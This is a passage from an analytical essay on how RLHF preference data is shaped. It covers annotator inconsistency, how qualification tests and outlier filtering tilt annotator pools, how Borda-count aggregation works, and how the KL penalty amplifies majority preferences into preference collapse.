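But the ratio measures how much people vary their scores across different prompts on one theme, not whether they repeat their answers, and Li and colleagues built the dataset so that the prompts would differ in harmfulness. For example, five prompts about self-harm might run from a plea for help to a request for instructions. One annotator might score them 80, 85, 85, 90 and 90, and another 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If their ratings vary equally across the whole dataset, the first annotator counts as more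 consistent and also has the higher average (86 against 50), though the second may just have read the prompts more carefully.

The researchers used the same ratio to identify inconsistent annotators, and they claim that filtering them out flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all annotators, 17 of the 150 labels changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. Filtering therefore flipped 11.3% of the labels, and the published 18.6% seems to come from adding the 17 and the 11. Some borderline labels would flip with any random half of the annotators, but they don't report how many. The researchers also didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they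 say whether that would help is an open question.

### Who should get the kidney?

Studies that deliberately ask people the same question again provide better evidence. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their comparisons. They chose the same answer 74% of the time when they had first called it much better and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. In some of the remaining comparisons, they may have changed to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

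Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people made the same moral choices repeatedly over two weeks. Participants decided which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, given facts such as the years of life each would gain and how many people depended on them. They made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions, and six scenarios appeared in every session with the layout shuffled. Nineteen people in one study and 52 in another completed enough choices to analyse. They gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on easy scenarios, and 86% to 88% of the time on the controversial scenarios in the larger study.

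Giving one's usual answer 86% of the time is less stable than it sounds, because the lowest possible score is 50%. If we pick two of such an annotator's answers to the same question at random, they will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

People took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, so haste doesn't seem to be the cause. Boerstler and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave to each fact, and found that people were less stable when the two patients' totals were closer. Someone who thinks two patients are equally deserving can choose a different one each day without changing their mind.

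But people's rules may also shift between sessions. In the larger study, models trained on different sessions from the same person agreed on about 80% of possible choices, while models of different people agreed on 73%. Some of the disagreement between sessions comes from the modelling, since even models of simulated participants who followed a fixed rule agreed on only 89%.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a follow-up study with 404 people to examine whether such changes are mistakes or second thoughts. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the scenario. The researchers grouped participants by whether their answers were stable and whether their apparent decision rules were stable. Both were stable for 147 people, both were unstable for 153, and each of the two mixed groups had about 50 people. When models were trained on one person's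 choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The difference was 5 points for a single model trained on everyone's choices.

People whose answers were stable tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. A developer should trust their earlier answers if they were getting tired, but their later ones if they had worked out what they cared about. When people's answers change, developers can give extra weight to recent answers if the change of mind is real, or use training methods that tolerate mislabelled data if the switching is random. Choices alone don't show which has happened, so Keswani and colleagues want developers to collect people's reasons too.

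### Swapped choices

People will also give reasons for choices they never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers, 20 times each. In four of the 20 comparisons, Wu then presented the rejected answer as their choice and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for failing to notice such a swap. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One participant had chosen an answer about how the planet Venus came to be associated with the devil. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, they praised its "specific and accurate information".

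This doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Participants made them before the swap, with both answers in view, and Wu never asked them to choose again. In 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation still described the answer the person had originally chosen, so these participants seem to have remembered what they liked about it. Another 35.5% of explanations were too vague to trace to either answer. Ordinary annotation also involves no swaps, and the annotator's choice goes straight into the dataset. The experiment is better evidence against relying on written reasons, because 21% of the explanations defended the content of an answer the person had rejected.

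### When can a noise model absorb the inconsistency?

Engineers can reply that training already allows for inconsistent people. The Bradley-Terry model expects annotators to switch most often when two answers are close, much as participants did in the kidney studies. Random non-attitudes don't do much harm either. If 20 of 100 annotators click at random and the other 80 split 70–30 in favour of answer A, A's expected share is 66%. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66, but A still wins. A richer model can also give each annotator i a reliability, λᵢ:

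P(annotator i prefers A) = σ(λᵢ[r(x, A) − r(x, B)])

An annotator who clicks at random gets a λᵢ near zero, so their clicks have almost no effect on the scores. This works if the developer has enough judgements from each annotator to estimate λᵢ, and if the errors don't depend on what the answers are like.

Suppose instead that 30 of the 100 have no view and all pick B because it is longer. A's share falls to 49%, so the majority now favours B. Hiring more annotators wouldn't help if the new ones had the same habit. The developer could add a term for length to the model, but would first have to suspect that length was influencing the choices, and some people do want longer answers.

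Wu also trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels. In the smaller of two models, reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing those on the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Real annotators should do less damage, because Wu reversed all of the close pairs and an undecided person would reverse only about half.

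Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer noise models exist, but argue that no single one can replace the separate remedies. Their evidence that inconsistency favours permissive ratings is weak, for the reasons above. They have a stronger case when annotators understand a word differently. If most annotators take "helpful" to mean "informative", a careful annotator who takes it to mean "comforting" will keep disagreeing with the scores, and the model will give that annotator a low λᵢ, as it would a careless one. It could do the same to the 30 who prefer answer B, if they also disagree with the majority on related questions.

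## How does the choice of annotators tilt the data?

A low reliability weight reduces an annotator's influence after the developer has hired them. The developer can also reduce a group's influence earlier, by choosing whom to hire.

Suppose 100 people apply to compare answers about assisted dying. Sixty prefer answer A and 40 prefer B. The developer gives everyone a qualification test whose answer key follows the majority's view, and 90% of A's supporters pass but only 45% of B's. That lets through 54 supporters of A and 18 of B, so the working pool splits 75–25 even though nobody has changed their mind.

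In general,

odds of A in the pool = odds of A among applicants × (pass rate of A's supporters / pass rate of B's supporters)

Here the odds in favour of A rise from 1.5 (60/40) to 3. The test's difficulty alone doesn't change the split, which would stay at 60–40 if 80% of both groups failed. The effects of successive stages on the odds multiply. If a later check for outliers removed a third of B's remaining supporters and none of A's, the odds would rise to 4.5 and the split to 82–18. The gap between the two reward scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so it would grow from 0.41 to 1.50 over both stages.

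These pass rates are invented, but a harmless-looking test could produce similar ones. A test might have 20 comparisons and a pass mark of 15. Eighteen comparisons are about things like clarity, and every applicant has an 80% chance of matching the researchers' choice on each. The other two are about contested questions, where A's supporters always match the researchers and B's supporters never do. On this test, 87% of A's supporters would pass, compared with 50% of B's.

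### Where annotators come from

The pool of applicants is unusual even before any screening test. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 50 papers that used human feedback to steer large language models. Almost all relied on crowd workers, mostly from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Upwork, Scale AI and Surge AI. A 2016 survey cited in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) found that American MTurk workers were younger and more often white than Americans in general.

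Annotator pools can differ greatly between platforms and countries. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a degree. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers have published about their training data, reports that Anthropic's 2022 annotators all lived in the United States and that 68% were White.

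Language differences can also produce disagreements that look like mistakes. Fleisig and colleagues mention Venezuelan workers whose image labels seemed wrong because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations. A test with an English answer key would have marked those labels as errors.

### How OpenAI chose InstructGPT's annotators

The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), gives an unusually full account of a qualification test. The researchers wanted annotators who were good at spotting harmful text and sensitive to the preferences of different groups. They scored applicants on four things:

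- whether they flagged the same texts as sensitive as the researchers did, where "sensitive" covered anything likely to arouse strong negative feelings, including political and judgemental text
- whether they ranked answers in the same order as the researchers
- how well they wrote answers to sensitive prompts, as rated by the researchers from 1 to 7
- which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech about

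Applicants had to meet the 75% cut-off on the first two criteria and score about 6 out of 7 on the third. The fourth was a substitute for hiring by demographic group, which the researchers said they couldn't legally do. The final choice was subjective.

The test measured both skill and opinion. An applicant could lose marks for missing an obvious slur, or for thinking that a harsh political remark was ordinary politics. Combining the two is fine on Coyne's extension account, but not if someone later treats the results as the public's view.

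OpenAI checked whether its annotators had unusual preferences. A second group, from the same vendors but not screened, preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened group did. The researchers also split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by the group left out.

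This is reassuring about ordinary requests but weak evidence about contested ones. GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so supporters and opponents of assisted dying would probably both have preferred InstructGPT. The five-way split also compared only people who had passed the test, so it can't show what the test removed.

### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Chalkidis reviewed the documents for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. Nearly all the detail about how annotators were hired and screened came from papers published in 2022 and 2023. Meta's Llama 2 paper, for example, describes tests of reading, writing and "alignment with our sensitive topics guidelines", though these may have applied only to people who wrote example answers. Chalkidis found nothing on how annotators were chosen for GPT-4 or its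 successors, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen.

A newer OpenAI disclosure, the *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, adds little. It lists "human-generated text" among the model's training data, but that phrase doesn't identify the people who wrote the text.

If the outside platforms that manage Anthropic's crowd workers also set the tests, Anthropic may not know exactly how they chose its annotators. This market is also changing quickly, and Wan and colleagues name Turing and Mercor among the companies that have entered it.

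*PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports that about 40% of the annotators were the project's own researchers and trained specialists, and the rest were contractors. Applicants took a qualification task, and only those who agreed with expert labels often enough became annotators. The team says this process laid the foundation for high agreement between annotators. Some of that agreement probably comes from better training, but selecting people who agree with the same experts also raises their agreement with one another.

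At least one developer still required annotators to agree with experts on an entry test in 2024 and 2025. Nobody can calculate how far such tests tilt commercial preference data without knowing who failed them. Coyne notes that technical reports often justify choices like these only partly or not at all.

### Removing outliers, and who stays

Selection continues after hiring, when annotators judged careless can be removed. A common way to find them is to look for people who often disagree with everyone else. One such method, CrowdTruth, scores annotators by their agreement with others, with some allowance for ambiguous items. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) used it to remove low scorers from two datasets about offensive comments. In a set of YouTube comments on American cable news, it removed 8 Democrats, 9 Republicans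 and 8 Independents. In a set of toxic comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, it removed 3 Democrats, 12 Republicans and 2 Independents.

Those counts don't establish that the filter was biased against Republicans, because that depends on how many there were to begin with. But the filter sharply raised agreement among Republicans, from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.185 to 0.307, which brought them level with the other two groups. Either it removed a dozen careless people or it removed a dissenting wing of the party, and we can't tell which from the agreement scores. Filtering for inconsistency instead can also alter the data. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this, some majority harm labels changed.

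Annotators also choose which tasks they complete. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, interviewed nine MTurk workers about labelling hate speech. One said he abandoned tasks that clashed with his values. Others followed the instructions even when they disagreed, partly because a client who dislikes the work can refuse to pay. One avoided subjective judgements for that reason.

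When a client refuses to pay for a worker's answers, the worker's approval rate falls, which can exclude them from later jobs. Hettiachchi and colleagues, like many MTurk clients, admitted only people with more than 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%. These requirements keep out spammers, but they could also keep out people whose honest answers displeased earlier clients. I don't know of any measurement of how often that happens.

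People who stay may also do very different amounts of work. Anthropic's 2022 project favoured the most prolific of its MTurk workers, and Fleisig and colleagues warn that a few busy annotators can dominate a dataset when nobody caps their output. For *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022), 186 Americans wrote moral rules about chatbots' replies. Conservatives were 25% of the workers and wrote 22% of the annotations, a rough check that suggests unequal workloads made only a small difference there.

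### How well do traits predict labels?

An unrepresentative pool tilts the data only if the groups it over-represents label things differently. Hettiachchi and colleagues tested this with 109 American MTurk workers, who each labelled 30 tweets sent to women in public life. In the first round, they decided only whether each of 15 tweets was hate speech. Two researchers and a legal expert had already labelled the tweets.

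Left-leaning workers agreed with the experts on 70.3% of tweets, right-leaning workers on 62.6% and centrists on 57.5%, a difference of one or two tweets out of 15. The higher agreement does not necessarily mean that left-leaning workers were better at recognising hate speech against women, because they applied the label to only 29% of tweets, compared with 42% for right-leaning workers, and the experts considered most of the tweets harmless. Someone who never used the label would have agreed with the experts about 64% of the time, more often than the average centrist did.

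The correlations with personality are also surprising. Workers who put more weight on acting on their moral principles agreed with the experts less (a correlation of −0.61) and labelled more tweets as hateful (0.57). So did workers with more "benevolent" sexist attitudes, which are patronising rather than hostile (−0.47 and 0.48). If the researchers had dropped everyone who disagreed with the experts too often, they would have tended to lose both groups, and the tweets would have looked less hateful.

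Gender made no significant difference to workers' agreement with the experts. Women labelled more tweets as hateful than men did in the first round (42% against 31%), but the difference wasn't significant in the second round, when workers also had to choose a type of hate speech.

Null results are common elsewhere too. Fleisig and colleagues describe work by Orlikowski and colleagues in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation, each alone, didn't effectively predict disagreement about hate speech. Biester and colleagues found no significant gender differences across several tasks. In Fleisig's earlier work, race mattered but gender and education didn't, while people's social media habits and opinions about online toxicity helped a lot. Nationality may also be a weaker guide than it seems. When Salminen and colleagues collected ratings from 50 countries, the ratings differed between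 countries but differed more between individuals.

Hettiachchi and colleagues summarise a study by Sap and colleagues in which conservative annotators, and those with more racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic but more likely to call African American English toxic. These differences push the total number of toxic labels in opposite directions, so a developer who looked only at the total could miss them.

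These modest links limit how much an unrepresentative pool can change the labels. Based on the shares of tweets that left- and right-leaning workers labelled as hateful, a pool split evenly between them would apply the label to 35% of tweets, and a pool that was 75% left-leaning would apply it to 32%. The share of left-leaning annotators rises by 25 points, but the share of tweets labelled hateful falls by only three. A test that selects annotators by their answers can have a larger effect because it doesn't rely on a link between politics and those answers. In the assisted-dying example, it raised the pool's preference for answer A from 60% to 75%. Developers who worry about tilt should therefore check their answer keys at least as carefully as their annotators' demographics. An unrepresentative pool would also have a larger effect on a question like abortion, if politics predicts people's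 answers better there than it does for rude tweets.

### Can one group predict what offends another?

An unrepresentative pool would matter less if annotators could accurately judge what offends other people, because the developer could ask them to answer on others' behalf. Pandita and colleagues examined this by asking Democrats, Republicans and Independents to say whether each of the YouTube comments offended them, and then to guess whether it would offend members of the other groups.

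The table shows how closely guesses matched the target group's answers, on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The second column shows how closely members of that group agreed with one another.

| Group being guessed about | Agreement within the group | Democrats' guesses | Republicans' guesses | Independents' guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.176 | – | 0.140 | 0.183 |
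| Republicans | 0.139 | 0.127 | – | 0.163 |
| Independents | 0.208 | 0.145 | 0.171 | – |

Independents guessed most accurately. Their guesses about Democrats and Republicans matched each party's answers slightly better than that party's members matched one another. Pandita and colleagues suggest that a project with a small budget could use Independents to approximate both parties, though they warn that most people may miss coded insults aimed at a small group.

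I'd be more cautious, because every number in the table is low. Democrats barely agree with one another, so Independents can easily agree with them just as much. People's reactions also don't follow party lines as neatly as those guessing them might expect. One comment mocked Democrats over how they count Covid deaths, and 78% of the Republicans who rated it found it offensive, compared with 66% of the Democrats.

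### Testing for skill without testing for opinion

Developers still need to screen annotators. Some applicants click at random to collect the money, and Hettiachchi and colleagues excluded nine workers who failed simple attention checks. Some questions also need expertise. An annotator who can't read a statute shouldn't judge whether an answer describes Oregon's assisted-dying law correctly.

An unusual answer to a contested question may reflect carelessness or a minority view. *How Humans Help LLMs* makes the related point that existing quality checks have problems with preference data. Fleisig and colleagues recommend including a few control items on which no reasonable person could disagree. For assisted dying, one item could pair a coherent argument for legalisation with a muddled one, and a second could do the same with arguments against. A competent annotator should get both right whatever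 they think of the law.

Another option is to test whether applicants understand the task. Ziems and colleagues required applicants to answer six of seven questions correctly about the study's definitions, such as what counts as a moral rule, and then checked their practice work by hand. Applicants can pass such a test whatever their politics. The resulting pool still leaned liberal, so a fair test doesn't correct for a politically unbalanced set of applicants.

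Developers can also check a test by comparing the pass rates of supporters and opponents of assisted dying. They should ask applicants for their views after the test, so that being asked doesn't influence their test answers. If the pass rates differ, developers can check each question as exam boards do, looking for those on which one group does worse than another even among people with the same score on the rest of the exam. In the 20-question example, this would single out the two contested comparisons, and removing them would equalise the pass rates.

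Sometimes the tilt can't be traced to any single question. If reading skill correlates with education, and education with views on assisted dying, even a pure reading test will tilt the pool. The developer can then keep the test and either recruit more people from the side that passes less often or reweight later to correct the balance.

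## What happens when conflicting judgements are pooled into one reward?

A developer has to turn annotators' disagreements into scores. With two answers this is straightforward. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer answer A about assisted dying and 40 prefer answer B, the gap between the two scores can represent that split. With three or more answers, there may be no set of scores that fits every split, so training produces a compromise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that this compromise follows a voting rule called the Borda count.

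### A third answer

Suppose the annotators also see answer C, which makes the same argument as B but makes it badly. Sixty annotators want a neutral answer, and failing that a well-written one, so they rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40 want the assistant to side with the patient, however clumsily, and rank them B, C, A. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores give these predictions:

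| Comparison | Annotators' real split | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60–40 | 42–58 |
| A against C | 60–40 | 78–22 |
| B against C | 100–0 | 82–18 |

Sixty annotators rank answer A first, and it beats each rival 60–40. But the reward model scores B highest and predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

This happens because training raises an answer's score when it wins more often than the model predicts and lowers the score when it wins less often. The scores stop changing when each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. The Borda count is 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B (which wins 40% of the time against A and always against C) and 0.2 for C. Ranking answers by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons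 and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

Without C, answer A would have won. Nobody changed their mind about A or B, but adding C, a worse version of B, put B first. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce such near-copies all the time, because they reword the same few answers. The scores can then depend on how many versions of an answer happened to be in the sample.

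The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If A's 60 supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win with 0.6. They would need to know roughly how everyone else was voting, which makes this hard for an ordinary crowd worker but easier for an organised group.

If a developer keeps only the majority's choice for each pair, a different answer wins. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. Answer A comes first because it wins both of its contests. This filtering, which looks like routine data cleaning, can determine which answer the assistant learns to give.

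Neither rule is obviously right. Answer A is the last choice of 40 people, and B is nobody's last choice. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over those that some people love and others hate, though critics say it rewards blandness. So pooling judgements into one reward may well move an assistant towards a compromise, and doesn't in itself move it towards extremes.

Pooling does lose information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that mention it. An average of everyone's benefits would favour mentioning the grant, because leaving it out hurts poorer students much more than it helps well-off ones. But comparisons record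 only which answer each person preferred, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They add that giving more weight to strong feelings could let the people with the most extreme preferences determine the result.

The researchers also tested pooling on real data, using Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. Annotators had judged half of these by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The researchers then had reward models score pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick an assistant into helping with something harmful. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. Pooling thus produced a compromise between the two standards, and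 the model's single score did not show that they conflicted.

### From 60–40 to 98–2

A small lead in score can still become an overwhelming lead in the assistant's behaviour. The exact solution to the RLHF objective, which DPO shares, gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Dividing the probability of A by that of B removes the normalising constant:

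π(A)/π(B) = [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If a share p of annotators prefers A, a reward model that fits the data exactly will have learned that

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p/(1 − p))

Substituting the second line into the first gives

π(A)/π(B) = [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the first factor is 1, and the trained assistant's odds are the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues proved an equivalent result, and report that β is usually 0.1 or lower. A 60–40 split in favour of answer A has odds of 1.5. At β = 0.1, the assistant's odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so it gives answer A about 98% of the time.

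| Annotators preferring A | Assistant gives A at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.999% |
| 75% | 75% | 99.998% | over 99.999% |

The 75% row matches the pool left by the skewed qualification test, which doubled the odds in favour of A. Training at β = 0.1 raises that factor of 2 to the tenth power, so the test multiplies the finished assistant's odds of giving A rather than B by 1,024. The share of B replies falls from about one in 59 with the original applicants to about one in 59,000 with the selected pool.

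Training amplifies whatever the reward model has learned, which isn't always the majority's view. In the example with answer C, the reward model scored B above A by 0.31. If the starting model had been equally likely to give each of the three answers, training at β = 0.1 would make the assistant give B about 95% of the time, although 60 of the 100 annotators prefer A to B.

Setting β to 1 would restore the original proportions in the two-answer case, but if 90% of annotators reject a false answer in favour of a true one, the assistant would still give the false answer one time in ten. Slocum and colleagues attribute this problem to the KL penalty, which both keeps the assistant's answers varied and keeps them close to what the starting model would write. A developer can't strengthen one effect without strengthening the other. Their method, soft preference learning, changes the objective so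 that developers can adjust each separately.

### Preference collapse

Preference collapse happens when a trained model almost stops giving the answers that a minority of people prefer. The term comes from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which describes how it can result from a small β or a lopsided starting model. A lopsided starting model can cause collapse even when β = 1 and the reward model is perfect.

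Suppose the starting model is 99 times as likely to give A as B, and 75% of annotators prefer B. At β = 1, the odds in favour of A fall only from 99 to 33, so the assistant still gives A 97% of the time. At β = 0.1, it gives B more than 99% of the time. Reducing β therefore weakens the starting model's influence, and a small enough β exaggerates the annotators' majority preference.

Xiao and colleagues tested how unevenly two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, split probability between pairs of generated answers to the same prompt before preference training. One answer usually got nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts and shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. The finding is less alarming than it sounds, because a model can express the same opinion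 in many wordings. Even a millionfold difference in probability between two exact paragraphs is weak evidence of how often the model takes either side.

Two results about the KL penalty are both correct, though they appear to conflict. Slocum and colleagues attribute collapse to the penalty, while *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that with no penalty, the best policy is to give the single highest-scoring answer every time, even if the reward perfectly captures what people want. A 51–49 split would then become 100–0. A weak penalty keeps B's probability above zero, but one reply in 59,000 is too rare to matter for most practical purposes.

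GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make the point more generally in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The reward, the starting model, and the type and strength of the penalty together define the training target, and under common settings that target already concentrates on a few answers. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that a different training algorithm won't help if it has the same target.

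### Can a minority view survive?

Some researchers have looked for a way to train on comparisons without reducing them to a single score for each answer. One reason is that majority preferences can form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. If a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the last third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A.

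*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward can represent majority preferences exactly when they contain no such cycles. It also proves that, if people's rankings are partly random in a particular way, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows.

Liu and colleagues also study an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind. It has two models compete to write the answer that annotators would prefer, and aims for the point at which neither can improve its chances by changing strategy. They find that, with almost no KL penalty, the resulting model still gives more than one answer if and only if no answer beats every other by a majority. In the three-way cycle above, it would give each answer a third of the time. Under their model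 of random rankings, an answer that beats all the others becomes rare as the number of answers grows, so they expect the method to preserve variety where fully optimised RLHF would collapse to a single answer.

Nash learning protects minorities less than it first appears to. In the example with answers A, B and C, A beats both B and C 60–40, so Nash learning would always give A, and the 40 who ranked it last would get nothing. A minority's answer survives under this method because majority preferences form a cycle, and its chances don't depend simply on how many people support it.

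The random-ranking assumption also matters. Opinions about assisted dying may fall along a scale from total prohibition to free access, with each person preferring answers nearer to their own position. The median voter theorem shows that the answer closest to the middle annotator then wins every contest. Variety is therefore least likely to survive on questions where opinions fall along one familiar scale.

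### Does training really follow the formula?

The step from 60–40 to 98–2 is a calculation about an ideal case, and real training departs from it in several ways.

The target depends only on the ratio r/β, so a β of 0.1 means little until we know how large the scores are. If a reward model learned gaps ten times too small, β = 0.1 would exactly cancel the error and a 60–40 split would stay at 60–40. If the gaps were twice as large as they should be, the same split would become 99.97–0.03. Xiao and colleagues note that reward models often overfit their data, and suggest that β may partly serve to correct the scale of the scores. On that reading, β itself would add little bias. Nobody can therefore work out from a company's published β alone how much its training amplifies a majority.

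The formula also assumes that the reward model has learned the split accurately. Most datasets have only one judgement per pair, so the model has to infer the 60–40 split from similar pairs. Its score for the balanced answer on assisted dying may depend mostly on what annotators preferred on abortion, immigration or tax. If 80% of annotators prefer balanced answers on those subjects, the model could overestimate the preference for one on assisted dying, where the split is closer.

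Using one model to score every prompt can also cause stranger failures. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model, which adds up weighted features of an answer, can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. This can happen because the model must use the same weights for all comparisons, and the weights that best fit the comparisons overall may get a unanimous one wrong. A model that could score each answer separately from the others would never make this error.

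Developers may also stop training before it reaches the target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* finds that, under idealised conditions, the logarithm of the odds between two outcomes changes linearly during training. If that roughly holds here, stopping halfway would halve the exponent, and a 60–40 split would become 88–12 instead of 98–2. Xiao and colleagues say OpenAI appears to have used early stopping, but object that this reduces the bias without removing it, because the target is still skewed.

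The exact solution also requires a model that can produce any mixture of answers, which real models can't do. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this makes collapse worse, because when the ideal mixture is out of reach, a small β makes the optimiser select whichever achievable policy earns slightly more reward, however narrow it is. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

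Collapse can happen even when the reward favours neither answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses training on problems where a program marks each answer right or wrong. In its simplified model, which leaves out the KL penalty, all correct answers earn the same reward, but one that starts slightly more probable than the others ends up with all the probability. The same process could produce an assistant that always gives answer A, so a narrow assistant is not enough evidence that training amplified a majority of annotators.

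Slocum and colleagues directly tested the variety of political views expressed by a small model trained with DPO. The model responded 32 times to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online political quiz, and another language model rated how far each response agreed with the statement. The responses varied less than those of a version trained with soft preference learning. This fits the theory but doesn't test the formula, because the researchers didn't compare the spread of responses with the spread of the annotators' views.

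### When amplification helps

For many questions, amplification is what a developer wants. Suppose each annotator has a 75% chance of recognising which of two answers describes Oregon's assisted-dying law correctly. An assistant that matched the annotators would get the law wrong a quarter of the time. At β = 0.1, the same amplification that suppresses minority views makes the assistant right 99.998% of the time. Slocum and colleagues compare this to a majority vote that filters out individual mistakes, and note that much of the disagreement in Anthropic's 2022 data is probably noise.

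Their mathematics experiments show a benefit and a drawback of training a model to give more varied answers. On the easiest problems in a set of school-level questions, a model trained with standard DPO was right on 34% of single attempts, compared with 24% and 22% for two versions trained for variety. On the hardest problems, with 128 attempts allowed, standard DPO found a correct answer 49% of the time and the milder of the two varied versions 58%. Concentrating on the likeliest answer helps when that answer is usually right, but when it is usually wrong the model needs to try others.

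Training applies the same exponent to a 75–25 split among annotators whether they disagree about what Oregon's law says or about whether the law is just.

Even on contested questions, it isn't clear that an assistant should give each answer as often as the population prefers it. An assistant that gave answer B to 40% of users would represent the annotators' preferences accurately, but those users would be picked at random to get a one-sided argument. One that always gave A would have collapsed by the definition above, yet every user would read the main arguments on both sides. Collapse does far more harm if the favoured answer is B, because the opposing arguments are then missing from nearly every conversation. On Coyne's view of annotators as a mini-legislature, always giving the winning answer is majority rule, with the drawback that the same people may lose every vote.

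### Nobody changes their mind

The jump from 60–40 to 98–2 resembles group polarisation in that a modest initial lean becomes a strong one in the same direction, but the change is in the assistant's answers, not the annotators' views. If a researcher surveyed the annotators again after the assistant's release, 60 would still prefer A and 40 would still prefer B.

Group polarisation and training can also have different results. In a polarising group, opinions become more extreme, so people who mildly favour legalising assisted dying may come to favour it strongly. Training changes how often the assistant gives each answer, and the most popular answer may be a moderate one. If 60% of annotators prefer the balanced answer, a small β produces an assistant that almost always gives that answer. Amplification makes the assistant more extreme only if the reward model scores the more extreme answer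 higher.

Training can also amplify a shift caused by group polarisation. If discussion among annotators raised support for A from 60% to 70%, the odds would grow from 1.5 to 2.3, and training at β = 0.1 would produce odds of about 4,800 to 1 instead of 58 to 1. Keeping annotators apart would prevent the first shift, but the trained assistant would still give answer A 98% of the time.

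## Why do like-minded groups become more extreme after discussion?

In the last example, discussion among annotators raised support for answer A from 60% to 70%. Those figures were invented, but psychologists have measured such shifts since 1961, when a master's student at MIT tested the common belief that committees are more cautious than individuals.

In *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, Stoner (1961) gave male management students twelve imaginary dilemmas. In one, a man with a secure job for life has an offer from a new company that might fail. Participants marked the lowest chance of the company's success at which they would advise him to move. They answered alone, discussed each dilemma until their group agreed on an answer, and then answered privately again. A group had shifted towards risk if it accepted worse odds than its median member had beforehand.

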